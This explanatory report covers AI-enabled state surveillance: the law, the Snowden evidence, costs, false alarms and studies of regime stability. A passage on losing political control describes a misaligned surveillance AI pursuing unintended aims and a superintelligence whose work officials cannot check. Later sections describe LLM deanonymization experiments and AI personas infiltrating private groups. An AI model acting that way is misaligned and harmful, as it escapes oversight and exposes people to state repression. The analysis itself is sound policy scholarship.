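# Keeping AI-Enabled State Surveillance Under Human Political Control

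## What a surveillance state is and what controlling it means

Mass surveillance is the monitoring of all or most of a population without individual suspicion, so it does not include tapping one suspect's phone under a warrant. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications, recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days, according to Just Security's July 2026 article *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. Before computers, states used people for mass surveillance. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had an estimated 189,000 civilian informants when the state collapsed in 1989.

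In *The Constitution in the National Surveillance State* (2008), the Yale constitutional lawyer Jack Balkin used "surveillance state" for a way of governing that democracies as well as dictatorships can adopt. Such a state collects and analyses information about populations to spot problems, head off threats and deliver services. Balkin traced it to the welfare state, which needs records to pay benefits, and to the Cold War security state, which paid for much of the technology. Because these needs don't end when a war does, he expected the surveillance state to be permanent, and he thought the only open choice was whether it would have sufficient controls. He called the authoritarian kind both a glutton and a miser, because it takes in all the information it can and releases none about itself. The democratic kind collects information more selectively and shares more about its own conduct.

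Orin Kerr, another American law professor, disagreed. In a reply that he announced in *The National Surveillance State*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, he argued that the government's goals had not changed. Computers had replaced human observers, which he saw as a problem of technology rather than a new form of government. If Kerr is right, legislators can mostly repair old rules as the machines change, whereas Balkin's view implies that a country needs standing institutions to supervise a permanent function of the state. AI gives both views some support, because the goals are still the old ones but machines now do enough of the observing to strain the institutions as well as the rules.

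An authoritarian government holds power without being really accountable to voters, but may leave people alone as long as they do not challenge its rule. A totalitarian government also tries to control private life and belief, usually through an official ideology, a single party and a secret police. Many historians doubt that any regime has achieved total control; Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union were often disorganised in practice. Entrenchment means that elections, courts, revolt and rivals can no longer end a government's hold on power. Lock-in is the extreme case, where the arrangement very probably lasts for an extremely long time. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody is publicly known to have built it, and the surveillance described below does not require AI that capable.

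### Collection, search and analysis

Surveillance has three steps. Collection is gathering data, search is looking up a person in it, and analysis is drawing conclusions from all of it. Much legal argument is about which of these steps a rule covers.

The U.S. National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) describes the technical process. Equipment extracts messages or call records from a signal, filters them, and stores what passes the filter. The report counts data as collected only once it is stored, because modern cables mix everyone's traffic together and a machine has to inspect all of it to find anything. An analyst then queries the database for everyone who has been in contact with a "seed", such as a phone number with a suspected link to a threat.

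One of the committee's invented examples shows how collection, search and analysis differ. A database holds a record of a call from one phone number to a second at 15:45, lasting under four minutes. Storing that record is collection, and retrieving it by typing in the first number is search. Another record shows a call from the second number to a third, 19 seconds after the first call ended. Neither record contains the conclusion that the person using the second number may be relaying messages, and drawing that conclusion is analysis.

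The committee found that even the intelligence agencies disagreed about what "collection" means. A similar disagreement between the NSA and its supervising court, over the word "archive", led NSA analysts to search a database of domestic phone records for several years without the required grounds for suspicion.

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to private life applies at every stage of bulk interception, and that the intrusion grows from each stage to the next. It rejected the British government's argument that no meaningful interference with privacy could happen until somebody selected a message for examination. The court identified four stages: intercepting and first storing the data; applying selectors, meaning identifiers such as an email address that pick out a person's communications; having analysts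 examine the material; and keeping, using and sharing the results. The four-stage division assumes, however, that people look at the material only after selectors have narrowed it down.

American courts disagree about whether the government needs a separate warrant to look up an American in data it has already lawfully collected. The main dispute concerns Section 702, a law that lets agencies target foreigners abroad without individual warrants and, in doing so, collect the messages of Americans in contact with them. In *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, the Congressional Research Service reports that a federal district court treated such a lookup as a new search, which presumptively needs its own warrant. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the specialised court that approves the programme's procedures, has consistently held that these lookups do not need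 a separate warrant.

In 2023 the NSA rewrote its rules so that "processing" raw data no longer counted as a query, according to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review. The rules defined processing to include "any machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize" the data. The surveillance court approved the change, and in 2024 it approved a CIA tool that automatically works through data as it arrives. The court reasoned that sorting data does not harm privacy until someone inspects the information or puts it to use. Under the rules, an action is not processing if it shows information to a person or uses the information without one. The note defends the court's position and proposes human observability as the test for when an automated step deserves closer legal scrutiny.

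There is a good argument that indexing messages by machine is not the same as reading them, since a search engine has to index every page before anyone can find one. But the protection for Americans under Section 702 depends on someone typing an American's name, number or address, which leaves a record that an auditor can check. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, matches on meaning. Just Security gives the example of an analyst who asks who is organising a protest. The model can bring up a person whose messages never contain the word "protest". The analyst would still need a foreign-intelligence purpose and a written justification, but the rule for looking up Americans would not be triggered, because nobody entered that person's identifier.

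Government purchases of data leave another gap in control at the first step, collection. The US Constitution does not bind private companies, and Balkin warned on his blog, Balkinization (2008), that this gives governments a growing incentive to let businesses collect data for them. Data brokers, which collect and sell personal data, now supply government agencies directly.

### The limit in the Snowden files

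In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large store of the agency's internal documents. The public debate that followed was mostly about how much data the NSA collected, but the documents are also the best evidence that people could use little of it.

The NSA used that gap to defend itself. In a memo reproduced in Techdirt's *Did The NSA Think The Public Can't Do Math?* (2013), the agency put the internet's traffic at 1,826 petabytes a day (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). It said that it "touched" 1.6 per cent of this traffic and selected 0.025 per cent of that part for review, so analysts looked at 0.00004 per cent of the world's traffic. The two percentages actually multiply to 0.0004 per cent, ten times the stated figure, or about seven terabytes a day. The *Joint Statement* from the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees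 American intelligence, repeated the smaller number. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that the press report had concerned the share of American traffic within the NSA's reach, about 75 per cent, but the agencies had replied with a share of the whole world's traffic.

Percentages alone cannot show whether a tiny fraction of traffic reflects restraint or a lack of capacity. The National Research Council found that limits on queries often kept analysts from examining more than a very small part of what the NSA held, which is some evidence of restraint.

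Some NSA staff, however, wrote that they had more information than they could handle. The Intercept (2015) published about a dozen internal NSA documents on the subject. "We are drowning in information," one analyst wrote in 2010. "And yet we know nothing. For sure." A deputy director told the agency's newsletter in 2011 that existing methods could not cope with the volume coming in. In a slideshow, GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, said that an analyst with three leads, one of them interesting, may have time to follow it up, but that three hundred leads with ten interesting ones are "probably not much use". The 2013 intelligence budget set aside $48.6 million for projects on "Coping with Information Overload". In some of the other documents, staff thought the agency was adjusting well.

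A top-secret British study from 2009 examined PRESTON, a programme that intercepted the communications of people and organisations named in warrants. The Intercept (2016) reported that the programme collected more than 5 million calls, messages and other items in six months, and that staff had not viewed 97 per cent of them. Legal restraint cannot explain this, because ministers had signed warrants for all of the interception and the study described the unviewed material as a concern. MI5, the domestic security service, warned the government in 2010 that it could collect "significantly more than it is able to exploit fully" and might miss life-saving intelligence as a result.

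Julia Angwin reported in *NSA Struggles to Make Sense of Flood of Surveillance Data* that William Binney, a former senior NSA official, had publicly said much the same. Binney left the agency in 2001, so he could not have seen its later systems from the inside. The mass collection also produced few results. James Ball, who worked on the Snowden files for the Guardian, recalls in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that when the NSA had to justify the collection to Congress, all it could show was one $8,500 donation to the Somali armed group al-Shabab.

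Intercepted data exposed people even when no one read it. The Washington Post examined a large cache of intercepted conversations and found that nine in ten of the people in it were not targets, according to an extract in Schneier on Security's *NSA Employee Flees to Hong Kong* (2014). NSA analysts had masked more than 65,000 references to Americans, yet the newspaper found nearly 900 more email addresses that it could strongly link to US citizens or people in the United States. Most people in the files were protected by a shortage of analysts to read them. Because no legislature enacted that protection, it can disappear without a change in the law.

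### Why the limit is going

Earlier computers did not remove the shortage of human attention. One NSA columnist observed that more computing power had tended to increase the demand for it, because each new tool produced more for somebody to look at. Language models, by contrast, can do much of the looking. Just Security notes that they can summarise thousands of documents together and interpret slang and allusion, whereas older tools handled each message in isolation.

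They can also combine data from different sources. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said in February 2026 that powerful AI can turn scattered and individually harmless records, many of which the US government may legally buy, into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". His co-founder Jared Kaplan told a court that it could combine millions of public camera feeds to track a whole population in real time. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* quotes both. After months of interviews with police, former intelligence officers and people in the AI industry, Ball concluded that existing models are good enough to do this and that only policy and budgets now prevent it.

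None of this evidence comes from measuring a working system. Kaplan made his statement while Anthropic was suing the Department of Defense over limits on this use of its models, and the agencies' own tools are classified. The direction is still hard to dispute, because language models already read, summarise and cross-reference text every day for ordinary customers. Their errors are a weaker safeguard than they seem. A model that invents facts produces poor intelligence, but a government that wants to frighten its opponents may not much mind if some people are on its list by mistake.

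### Two ways to lose political control

Political authority over a surveillance agency is people's recognised power to direct it, correct it and shut it down through elections, legislatures and courts.

In one, officials keep command of the system but no longer answer to the people who are supposed to command them. The European court warned of this when it said that secret surveillance, set up to protect a democracy, can damage or even destroy the way that democracy works. Milder forms have been documented. The FBI has searched Section 702 data for people arrested during protests and has run checks on political donors. The surveillance court found out and called the FBI's violations "persistent and widespread". But much of the NSA's collection abroad runs under a presidential order, with rules that the executive branch alone writes and supervises. Almost everything in the account of the NSA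 above is public because one contractor talked to journalists. Automation weakens this check too, because each analyst a machine replaces is one fewer person who might talk to a journalist or refuse an order.

In the other, the officials themselves stop directing the AI that runs the system. This can begin while the AI still follows orders. Suppose a model flags a man as a likely attacker and he never attacks anyone. The agency cannot tell whether the model was wrong or something intervened, so it has no reliable way to learn how often such warnings are false. Developers concede that they cannot yet inspect a running model to confirm that its reasoning is sound, and studies of automation suggest that people trust confident machine output too much. Officials in that position still sign the decisions, but the model makes more and more of them. In the graver version, the AI is misaligned, meaning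 that it pursues aims other than those its developers or operators intend. If the system were superintelligent, even diligent staff might be unable to tell, because they would be checking work they could not do themselves.

The remedies can conflict. A system that carries out every order from the top is safer against the second failure but more dangerous under the first, because it would obey a ruler who no longer answers to courts or voters. A system that can refuse orders offers some defence against such a ruler, but it can also overrule officials, perhaps wrongly.

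So anyone judging a surveillance system needs to apply three tests, and a good result on one does not make up for a bad result on another.

- **What can it see?** This covers the data that the state holds or can buy, and also the conclusions that its AI can draw from them. Counting what human analysts have read, as the NSA did in 2013, no longer answers it.
- **Whom does it obey?** The organisation chart gives the official answer. The real one depends on who can instruct the AI, change it or override its results, and on whether it does what those people intend.
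- **Can anyone outside correct it or remove it?** The United States did end its bulk collection of domestic phone records after the Snowden disclosures. Section 702 is a less comfortable case: the law lapsed in June 2026, and the surveillance went on under approvals that the court had already given.

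## Estimating what an AI surveillance system can see and what it costs

In a surveillance system, a camera or a clerk records something, software attaches a name to it, and a database joins it to whatever else the state holds on that person. A model then interprets the file and predicts what the person may do, and somebody acts on the prediction. The weakest of these steps limits the whole system. For the NSA in 2013, it was interpretation. Now that language models can do much of the interpreting, an estimate of what a state can see depends more on the other steps and on the system's cost and error rate.

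### Sensors and records

China has the largest camera network in the world. One estimate put it at more than 700 million cameras in August 2023, or one for every two people. An industry count for the end of 2019 was about 416 million, and the state network called Skynet had roughly 200 million that year. These totals are rough, and they matter less than they seem to. Ball observes that London is also full of cameras, but that nobody watches what they record.

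A camera adds to what the state can see only when its footage becomes a record that officials can search. Chinese local governments began buying that ability on a large scale in 2026, replacing old equipment with cameras and software that interpret a scene and find footage from a written description. Hikvision's *Guanlan AI Applications* (2026), which describes current video systems as able to "understand" what they see, is a press release from one of the main suppliers and should be read as advertising. Purchasing records are better evidence. Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, used them to map surveillance projects in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong for C4ADS, an American research group, and found the same architecture in all four regions. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, put the number of records at more than 300,000. These records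 show what officials ordered and from whom, but not how well the equipment works.

American police rely on a narrower kind of sensor, a camera that reads the number plate of each passing car and produces a searchable record. Flock Safety, a private company that sells these cameras to police, had more than 80,000 of them in 2025 and reported over 20 billion scans a month, about 70 for every registered vehicle in the country. Police can learn more about a driver's movements from a few of these cameras on main roads than from thousands of unwatched street cameras.

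Agencies also buy records that others collected, so an inventory of a government's own sensors will understate what it can see. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), a recorded discussion with the technology outlet 404 Media, the reporter Sam Biddle said that capabilities once associated with the NSA or the CIA are now on sale to any contractor.

### Putting names to people

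Some governments require people to identify themselves. Since 2017, China has required users of Weibo, a large social network, to register with their real names and identity numbers. Elsewhere, new software on existing cameras can be enough to identify people. On 16 November 2026, the Hong Kong police switched on facial recognition across SmartView, a camera network they had launched in 2024, so cameras that had recorded anonymous crowds could now identify people by name. *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported the force's assurances that it would delete personal data within six months and that officers would review whatever the software flagged.

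Writing under a pseudonym used to be safer than showing one's face, because a skilled investigator needed hours to identify an author. Two experiments in 2026 measured how much language models have changed that.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to their LinkedIn pages, and so to their real names. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web access a summary of what remained. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

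In a larger test, the same team matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 forum accounts. When set so that 99 per cent of its matches were right, the system found 45 per cent of the people, whereas an older statistical method found 0.1 per cent. The team estimated that the system would find about 27 per cent among 100 million candidates, at a looser setting where 90 per cent of matches are right. That pool is more than a thousand times larger than any they tested. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the test subjects had linked their accounts in public, so they were probably easier to find than people who are hiding. The agent also identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, but the researchers had to judge for themselves whether the matches were right.

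Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, took away web search as well. They gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no list of candidates and no writing samples. To rule out memorised answers, they used texts that had never been public under the author's name, or that appeared after the models' training data ended. The largest set was 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Claude Fable 5.2, a leading Anthropic model, correctly named the reviewer for 55 per cent of them. The only open-weight model tested, which anyone can download and run, identified 5 per cent.

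Fable named the account behind 31 per cent of comments from the discussion site Reddit, but its accuracy varied widely with how much the person had posted. It recognised 69 per cent of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the past year, and 2 per cent of those by people who had not posted there at all. The model seems to rely on what it learned about a writer in training, so it does badly with people who have published little. It also did better with longer texts, and identified who wrote 14 per cent of stories under 500 words and 43 per cent of those over 4,000. Disguising the writer's style makes identification somewhat harder. After another AI model had rewritten the Reddit comments in this way, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model, fell from 16.8 to 10.4 per cent.

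A government could do better than these averages suggest. Fable's guesses were right 87 per cent of the time when it gave a confidence of 25 per cent or more, so an agency could ignore the rest. Fable also identified 76 per cent of a sample when given the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers, compared with 55 per cent without the list. Governments have lists of their residents, and often much of what those residents have written.

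### Xinjiang and the steps from file to police visit

The best-documented system for linking such records is in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live. Its Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data from checkpoints, face-recognition cameras and devices that detect nearby phones with files on vehicles, bank accounts and health. Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that police used with the platform and published an analysis of its code in 2019. Officers used the app to enter details of each household, including blood type and electricity use, and the platform flagged people for them to investigate, such as someone who had used more power than normal or whose phone had dropped off the network.

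Much of the platform's logic was simple. For example, if the driver of a car was not its registered owner, the app prompted an officer to investigate the driver. Officials had decided in advance which ordinary acts were suspicious and had enough police to follow them up, so the platform did not have to infer anyone's opinions. According to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", their name for the internment camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention.

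Crude analysis was therefore enough for mass repression. A language model could also interpret the data, for example by reading a household's messages to work out whether an unusual electricity bill came from a new pottery kiln or from sheltering a fugitive. States have started trying general-purpose models for intelligence work. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic disrupted a suspected Chinese operation, apparently aligned with the government, that had misused its Claude models from December 2025.

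Prediction has the least evidence behind it. According to 404 Media, as cited by The Intercept, a predictive-policing unit in the US Department of Homeland Security analyses Americans' financial habits and has drivers pulled over. Suppose such a unit finds contraband in one car in ten. If officers stop only the drivers the model picks, they can't tell whether it does better than chance, because they don't learn how many other drivers were carrying contraband. To find out, they would have to stop some drivers at random, which is hard to justify to those drivers.

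Officials can misuse a result even when every earlier step works. Ball cites a case in which police used Flock cameras to follow a man across state lines and create a pretext for searching his car for cannabis. The cameras read the plates correctly and the database returned the right car, so accuracy figures would not have exposed the misuse. An auditor would have had to ask the officers why they were tracking the man.

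### The price of reading everything

Language models process text as word fragments called tokens. About 30,000 English words, more than most people say and write in a day, make 40,000 tokens. If 100 million people each produced that many tokens a day, the total would be 4 trillion. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, processing all of them with a language model would cost $400,000 a day, or $146 million a year, which is three times the amount in the 2013 American intelligence budget for coping with information overload.

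The assumed price of ten cents per million tokens covers quick reading by a cheap model that writes almost nothing in reply. Careful reading costs more. Desai and colleagues also had models judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, which included listing and explaining its evidence on each one. The documents averaged 751 words, or about 1,000 tokens, so this works out to roughly $27 per million tokens, 270 times the assumed price. At that rate, reading the output of 100 million people would cost $108 million a day, or $39 billion a year.

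No agency would need to read everything so carefully. Lermen and colleagues kept costs down by using a cheap model to pick the most likely match and an expensive one to check it. If a cheap model read all the population's text and Sol reread the most interesting 1 per cent, it would cost about $540 million a year.

As a comparison with human readers, the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for some 16.4 million East Germans, which matches the usual figure of one officer per 180 people. Including informants, the ratio was about one to 59. A country of 100 million would need roughly 556,000 officers to match the Stasi's full-time staffing, which would cost $28 billion a year at an assumed $50,000 each. At 250 words a minute, an officer would need two hours to read one person's 30,000 words. Each officer could therefore cover four people in a working day, and the entire force could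 cover about 2 per cent of the population.

| Who reads | Share of the text | Cost a year | Cost per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers at the Stasi's ratio | about 2% | $28 billion | $278 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol reads everything | 100% | $39 billion | $394 |
| Cheap model reads everything, Sol rereads 1% | 100% | $540 million | $5.40 |
| Cheap model reads everything | 100% | $146 million | $1.46 |

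These prices will fall. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. If Sol's $39 billion fell at that rate, it would be $3 billion after one year and about $230 million after two. But the decline slows from 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later, and at the slower rate the fall to $230 million would take more than three years. Reading intercepted messages also differs from answering test questions, so its cost may fall at a different rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, so the speed of the decline is much less certain than its direction.

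Analysing video is expensive. Suppose a model processes one frame a second and each frame takes up 250 tokens. A single camera then generates 21.6 million tokens a day, which cost $2.16 at ten cents per million. For 700 million cameras, the total is about $550 billion a year. Processing one frame a minute would cut this to $9 billion, but would miss most of what happens in a street. For now, a state that wants its video interpreted has to choose which footage to analyse, or use smaller specialised models that recognise only faces, plates and a few kinds of behaviour. These estimates exclude the cost of the cameras, the storage and the police who act on the results.

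### False alarms

When reading costs this little, a state can test everybody for something very rare, but the rarity means that most of the people it flags will be flagged wrongly. If 10,000 of the 100 million people are planning an attack, a test that catches 99 per cent of planners and clears 99 per cent of everyone else will find 9,900 planners. It will also flag 1 per cent of the other 99,990,000 people, which is 999,900. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged are planning an attack.

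If a second test had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would leave 9,801 planners and 9,999 innocent people, so about half of those still flagged would be planners. A third such test would leave about 9,700 planners and 100 innocent people.

Real tests seldom work like this, because they tend to use the same records and make mistakes about the same people. A reporter who covers armed groups talks to suspects, uses encrypted apps and travels to unusual places, so she looks suspicious in her messages, location data and bank statements alike. Suppose that a fifth of the people whom the first test wrongly flagged live in ways that always trigger the second test too. The list then keeps about 208,000 innocent people instead of 9,999, and fewer than one in twenty of the people on it are correctly flagged.

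Desai and colleagues measured this sort of dependence by having Fable attribute the same Reddit comments five times. It got about 30 per cent right in each run. If the runs had been independent, all five would have been right on roughly one comment in 400, but all five were right on 25 per cent of the comments and wrong on 63 per cent. Using a different model does not fully remove the dependence, because one model's familiarity with a writer also predicted whether another would recognise that writer.

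A far more accurate test would produce far fewer false alarms, and AI already performs some tests that accurately. In the same study, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly attributed to AI one of 9,687 English texts written by people, an error rate of 0.01 per cent. On 812 news articles published after its release, the rate was 0.5 per cent, although AI may have written some of those articles. In a screening of 100 million people, the first rate would produce 10,000 false alarms and the second 500,000. Researchers could measure the error rate because they had thousands of texts whose authors they knew, whereas few states have thousands of confirmed attackers against whom to check a prediction.

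The general formula, which Lermen and colleagues set out for matching accounts, shows what matters most:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Precision is the share of the system's reported matches that are correct, and π is the share of people who have a true match in the data. Of those people, T is the share the system matches correctly, and M is the share it matches to someone else. F is the share of people without a true match whom the system matches to someone anyway. When π is tiny, precision depends mainly on F.

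Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could find 9 per cent of the matches with 90 per cent precision. That precision would allow only about one false match per million unmatched accounts, but they tested the system on just 5,000. Even if it made no false matches in that test, its actual false-match rate could be as high as about six in 10,000, by the usual statistical bound. At that rate, more than 98 per cent of its reported matches would be wrong. Their result shows that a cautious system may work when matches are this rare, but it is not strong enough evidence to justify arresting anyone.

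A government that accepts the false alarms could also follow up every name. At $1 to $4 a profile, an AI agent could re-examine all one million people on the first list for $1 million to $4 million. A force as large as the Stasi, relative to population, could have an officer spend a full day on each person and finish the list in under two days. False alarms therefore protect people mainly where officials have to justify each case to someone else.

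Someone also has to set the threshold at which such a system flags a person. A lower threshold catches more people planning attacks but accuses more innocent people, and engineers cannot decide on technical grounds how many wrongful investigations are justified to catch one attacker. If ministers do not set the threshold, a contractor will, or it will be left to the model. A legislator who wants to check the results should ask how many people the system flagged, how many of them investigators confirmed or cleared, and how many real cases it missed, because a claim of "99 per cent accuracy" does not include these figures.

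### What superintelligence would add

The Stasi needed informants because people say some things only to those they trust. AI could also act as an informant. Ball imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that build up a posting history over several months and then get into the private chat groups where protesters organise. The scenario is hypothetical but assumes only existing models. Encryption gives no protection against this kind of infiltration, because a member of the group receives the messages in readable form.

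An AI informant might even pose as someone the group already knows. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate 565 Reddit accounts from only the username and the forum. The model knew 166 of these accounts well and could already identify them from real comments. For 45 per cent of those 166, it recognised the account in at least one of its own imitations. Nobody tested whether the imitations would fool a friend of ten years. A superintelligence could presumably do much better, and could place an informant in every group in the country at once. If people knew this was possible, they would have reason to distrust any online group, even one without an informant.

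Lie detection is more doubtful. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes a police equipment fair in Beijing where firms displayed cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". Fear, illness and a hot room also raise the pulse, so a better camera alone does not make lie detection more reliable. A superintelligent interrogator might instead catch lies by comparing each answer with everything else the state knows about the person and asking about the contradictions. That would expose lies about where someone was last Tuesday, but it would be less useful for questions about what they intend to do next year, because there may be no record of their plans and they may not have decided.

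More intelligence cannot fully make up for missing data. At its highest effort setting, Fable identified 8 per cent of comments from Reddit accounts it did not know, up from none at the lower settings. For accounts it knew very well, the figure was around 90 per cent at every setting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that advanced AI would speed up research much more in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation than in those that depend on slow physical experiments. By the same logic, analysis would improve faster than the sensor network, since somebody still has to build and install the microphones. Until then, a conversation on a hillside with no phones nearby would stay private. Encryption would still keep messages secret in transit, though not on a device the state had hacked.

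People also change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for. They can leave their phones at home, though in Xinjiang officials treated a silent phone as a reason to visit its owner. A silent phone is a useful signal only while most people keep theirs switched on. More commonly, people stop saying what they think. A government that can read every message in the country will then collect much feigned loyalty, and may know less than it supposes about what its people would do in a crisis.

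## Weighing the evidence that surveillance keeps governments in power

A government whose citizens feign loyalty may still be secure if its police can stop opponents before they organise. Economists and political scientists have tested this mostly in China. Their main difficulty is that police buy surveillance equipment where they expect trouble. A simple comparison of towns could therefore find the most protest where there are the most cameras, even if the cameras prevented many protests.

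### Facial recognition and protest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, got around this by using the weather. They counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news. They used government purchasing records to see how much facial-recognition AI the police in each prefecture (an area below the province) had bought. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

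To find out whether the purchases worked, the researchers looked at how strongly unrest responded to the weather, which affects how easily people can gather and which no police chief can choose. Leaving out a very small term and the control variables, their basic estimate was:

unrest = 0.92W − 0.23(W × A)

W is the unrest expected from the weather, and A is the stock of facial-recognition AI that the police had built up by the previous quarter, both in standard deviations from the average. When A was average, an increase of one standard deviation in W raised unrest by 0.92. When A was one standard deviation above average, the same increase raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. Buying high-resolution cameras alongside the AI cut the effect of the weather by about half, but cameras alone did not reduce unrest.

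Police cannot control the weather, but they do choose how much AI to buy, and forces that buy a lot may also be better at suppressing protest in other ways. To check for this, Beraja and colleagues looked at AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies. It made no clear difference, which suggests that the effect does not simply come from well-run local government. The basic estimate for police AI is significant only at the 10 per cent level, though it passes the usual 5 per cent test once they allow for differences in population.

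The measure of unrest also covers more than protests, which made up only a quarter of the events. The rest were demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott. Because the count comes from news reports, it would fall if the police kept reporters away. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have generally not suppressed news of local unrest, and that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats separately.

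"AI-tocracy" argues that repression and the AI industry feed each other, though it does not conclude that AI is the main reason for China's stability. Within two years of its first police contract from a restive prefecture, a firm produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for commercial customers. Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs, so the technology may already be replacing some of the officers who could refuse an order.

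### Arrests and welfare

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, asked how a dictatorship treats its population when it has better information. A ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from mildly dissatisfied people has to spend money on everyone, so that the mildly dissatisfied stay home when a protest starts. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper than spending on everyone. If this is right, better surveillance should lead to more arrests and less generous welfare.

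Xu tested the idea on the Golden Shield, a police information system that China introduced in stages. Its terminals scan identity cards in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner books a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerts police in the petitioner's home area, who stop the journey. Xu compared counties with and without a completed system, before and after completion, and estimated that it raised local spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 3.6 to 11.6 per cent. The range comes from two statistical methods that tend to err in opposite directions.

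A later phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. Police there detained about 0.095 more political prisoners per county each year than police elsewhere, compared with an average of 0.13. Across all the pilot counties, that is only about 60 more people a year. Spending on welfare and farming grew more slowly in places that had completed the first phase. The total shortfall, including a smaller and uncertain one in education, was about 60 per cent larger than the rise in security spending, so local governments moving money into security does not explain all of it.

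The prisoner figures cover only cases that human-rights groups had heard of, 4,531 over twelve years. Officials in southern Xinjiang sent more than three times as many people to internment camps in one week of June 2017. The estimate holds when Xu leaves out Xinjiang, Tibet and Beijing, but the data clearly miss a great deal of repression. Xu also had to use a list of about 40 police bureaus that had won a ministry award for the first phase to infer which prefectures had finished it. These bureaus may be unusually keen on other kinds of policing too.

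By 2017 the pilot counties were arresting no more dissidents than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that those who remained had learned to hide. An outsider who sees only the number of arrests therefore cannot tell whether a fall means that a surveillance system has succeeded or that it has stopped working.

Governments can also target opponents without cameras. Xu cites Venezuela, where in 2004 Hugo Chávez's government identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and circulated a list of them through the bureaucracy in a simple computer program. Those voters' earnings then fell by 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

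### Whether governments last longer

Comparisons within China cannot show whether surveillance keeps a government in power longer, because the Communist Party has ruled throughout. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) compares dictatorships around the world from 2001 to 2017. It uses experts' ratings of six practices: monitoring social media, censoring it, shutting it down, replacing it with state-controlled versions, filtering the internet and shutting the internet down. Only the first is surveillance, so the results may reflect censorship more than surveillance.

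When a government's digital repression score rose by one point, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of any protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58 per cent. Governments that increased digital repression also tended to increase torture and political killing, so digital methods added to physical violence rather than replacing it.

The evidence on survival is much weaker. In an average year a dictatorship had a 3.7 per cent chance of collapsing. Comparing countries with one another, Frantz and colleagues found that each extra point of digital repression was associated with a risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, but the result was not statistically significant under two other standard methods. When they followed the same governments over time, the effect was close to zero. One explanation is that well-organised dictatorships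 both last longer and censor more, with the censorship itself adding little to their survival. But only 41 regimes fell in those years, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Cambodia's government set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet in late 2014, and the number of protests fell from 36 that year to one in 2017. But it had also used brute force against the protesters, so the monitoring may explain little of the decline. Tunisia's dictatorship had the third-highest average score in the dataset, behind North Korea and Turkmenistan, and protesters overthrew it in 2011. The governments of Sudan, Bangladesh and Syria, also in the top twenty, fell after the period the data cover.

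### What informers did to East Germany

East Germany ran one of the densest informer networks in history, and its government fell anyway. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, measured the lasting damage from the spying. The Stasi's district offices decided how heavily to spy in their districts, while the central government made nearly all other policy. Neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border therefore had much the same policies but different numbers of informers.

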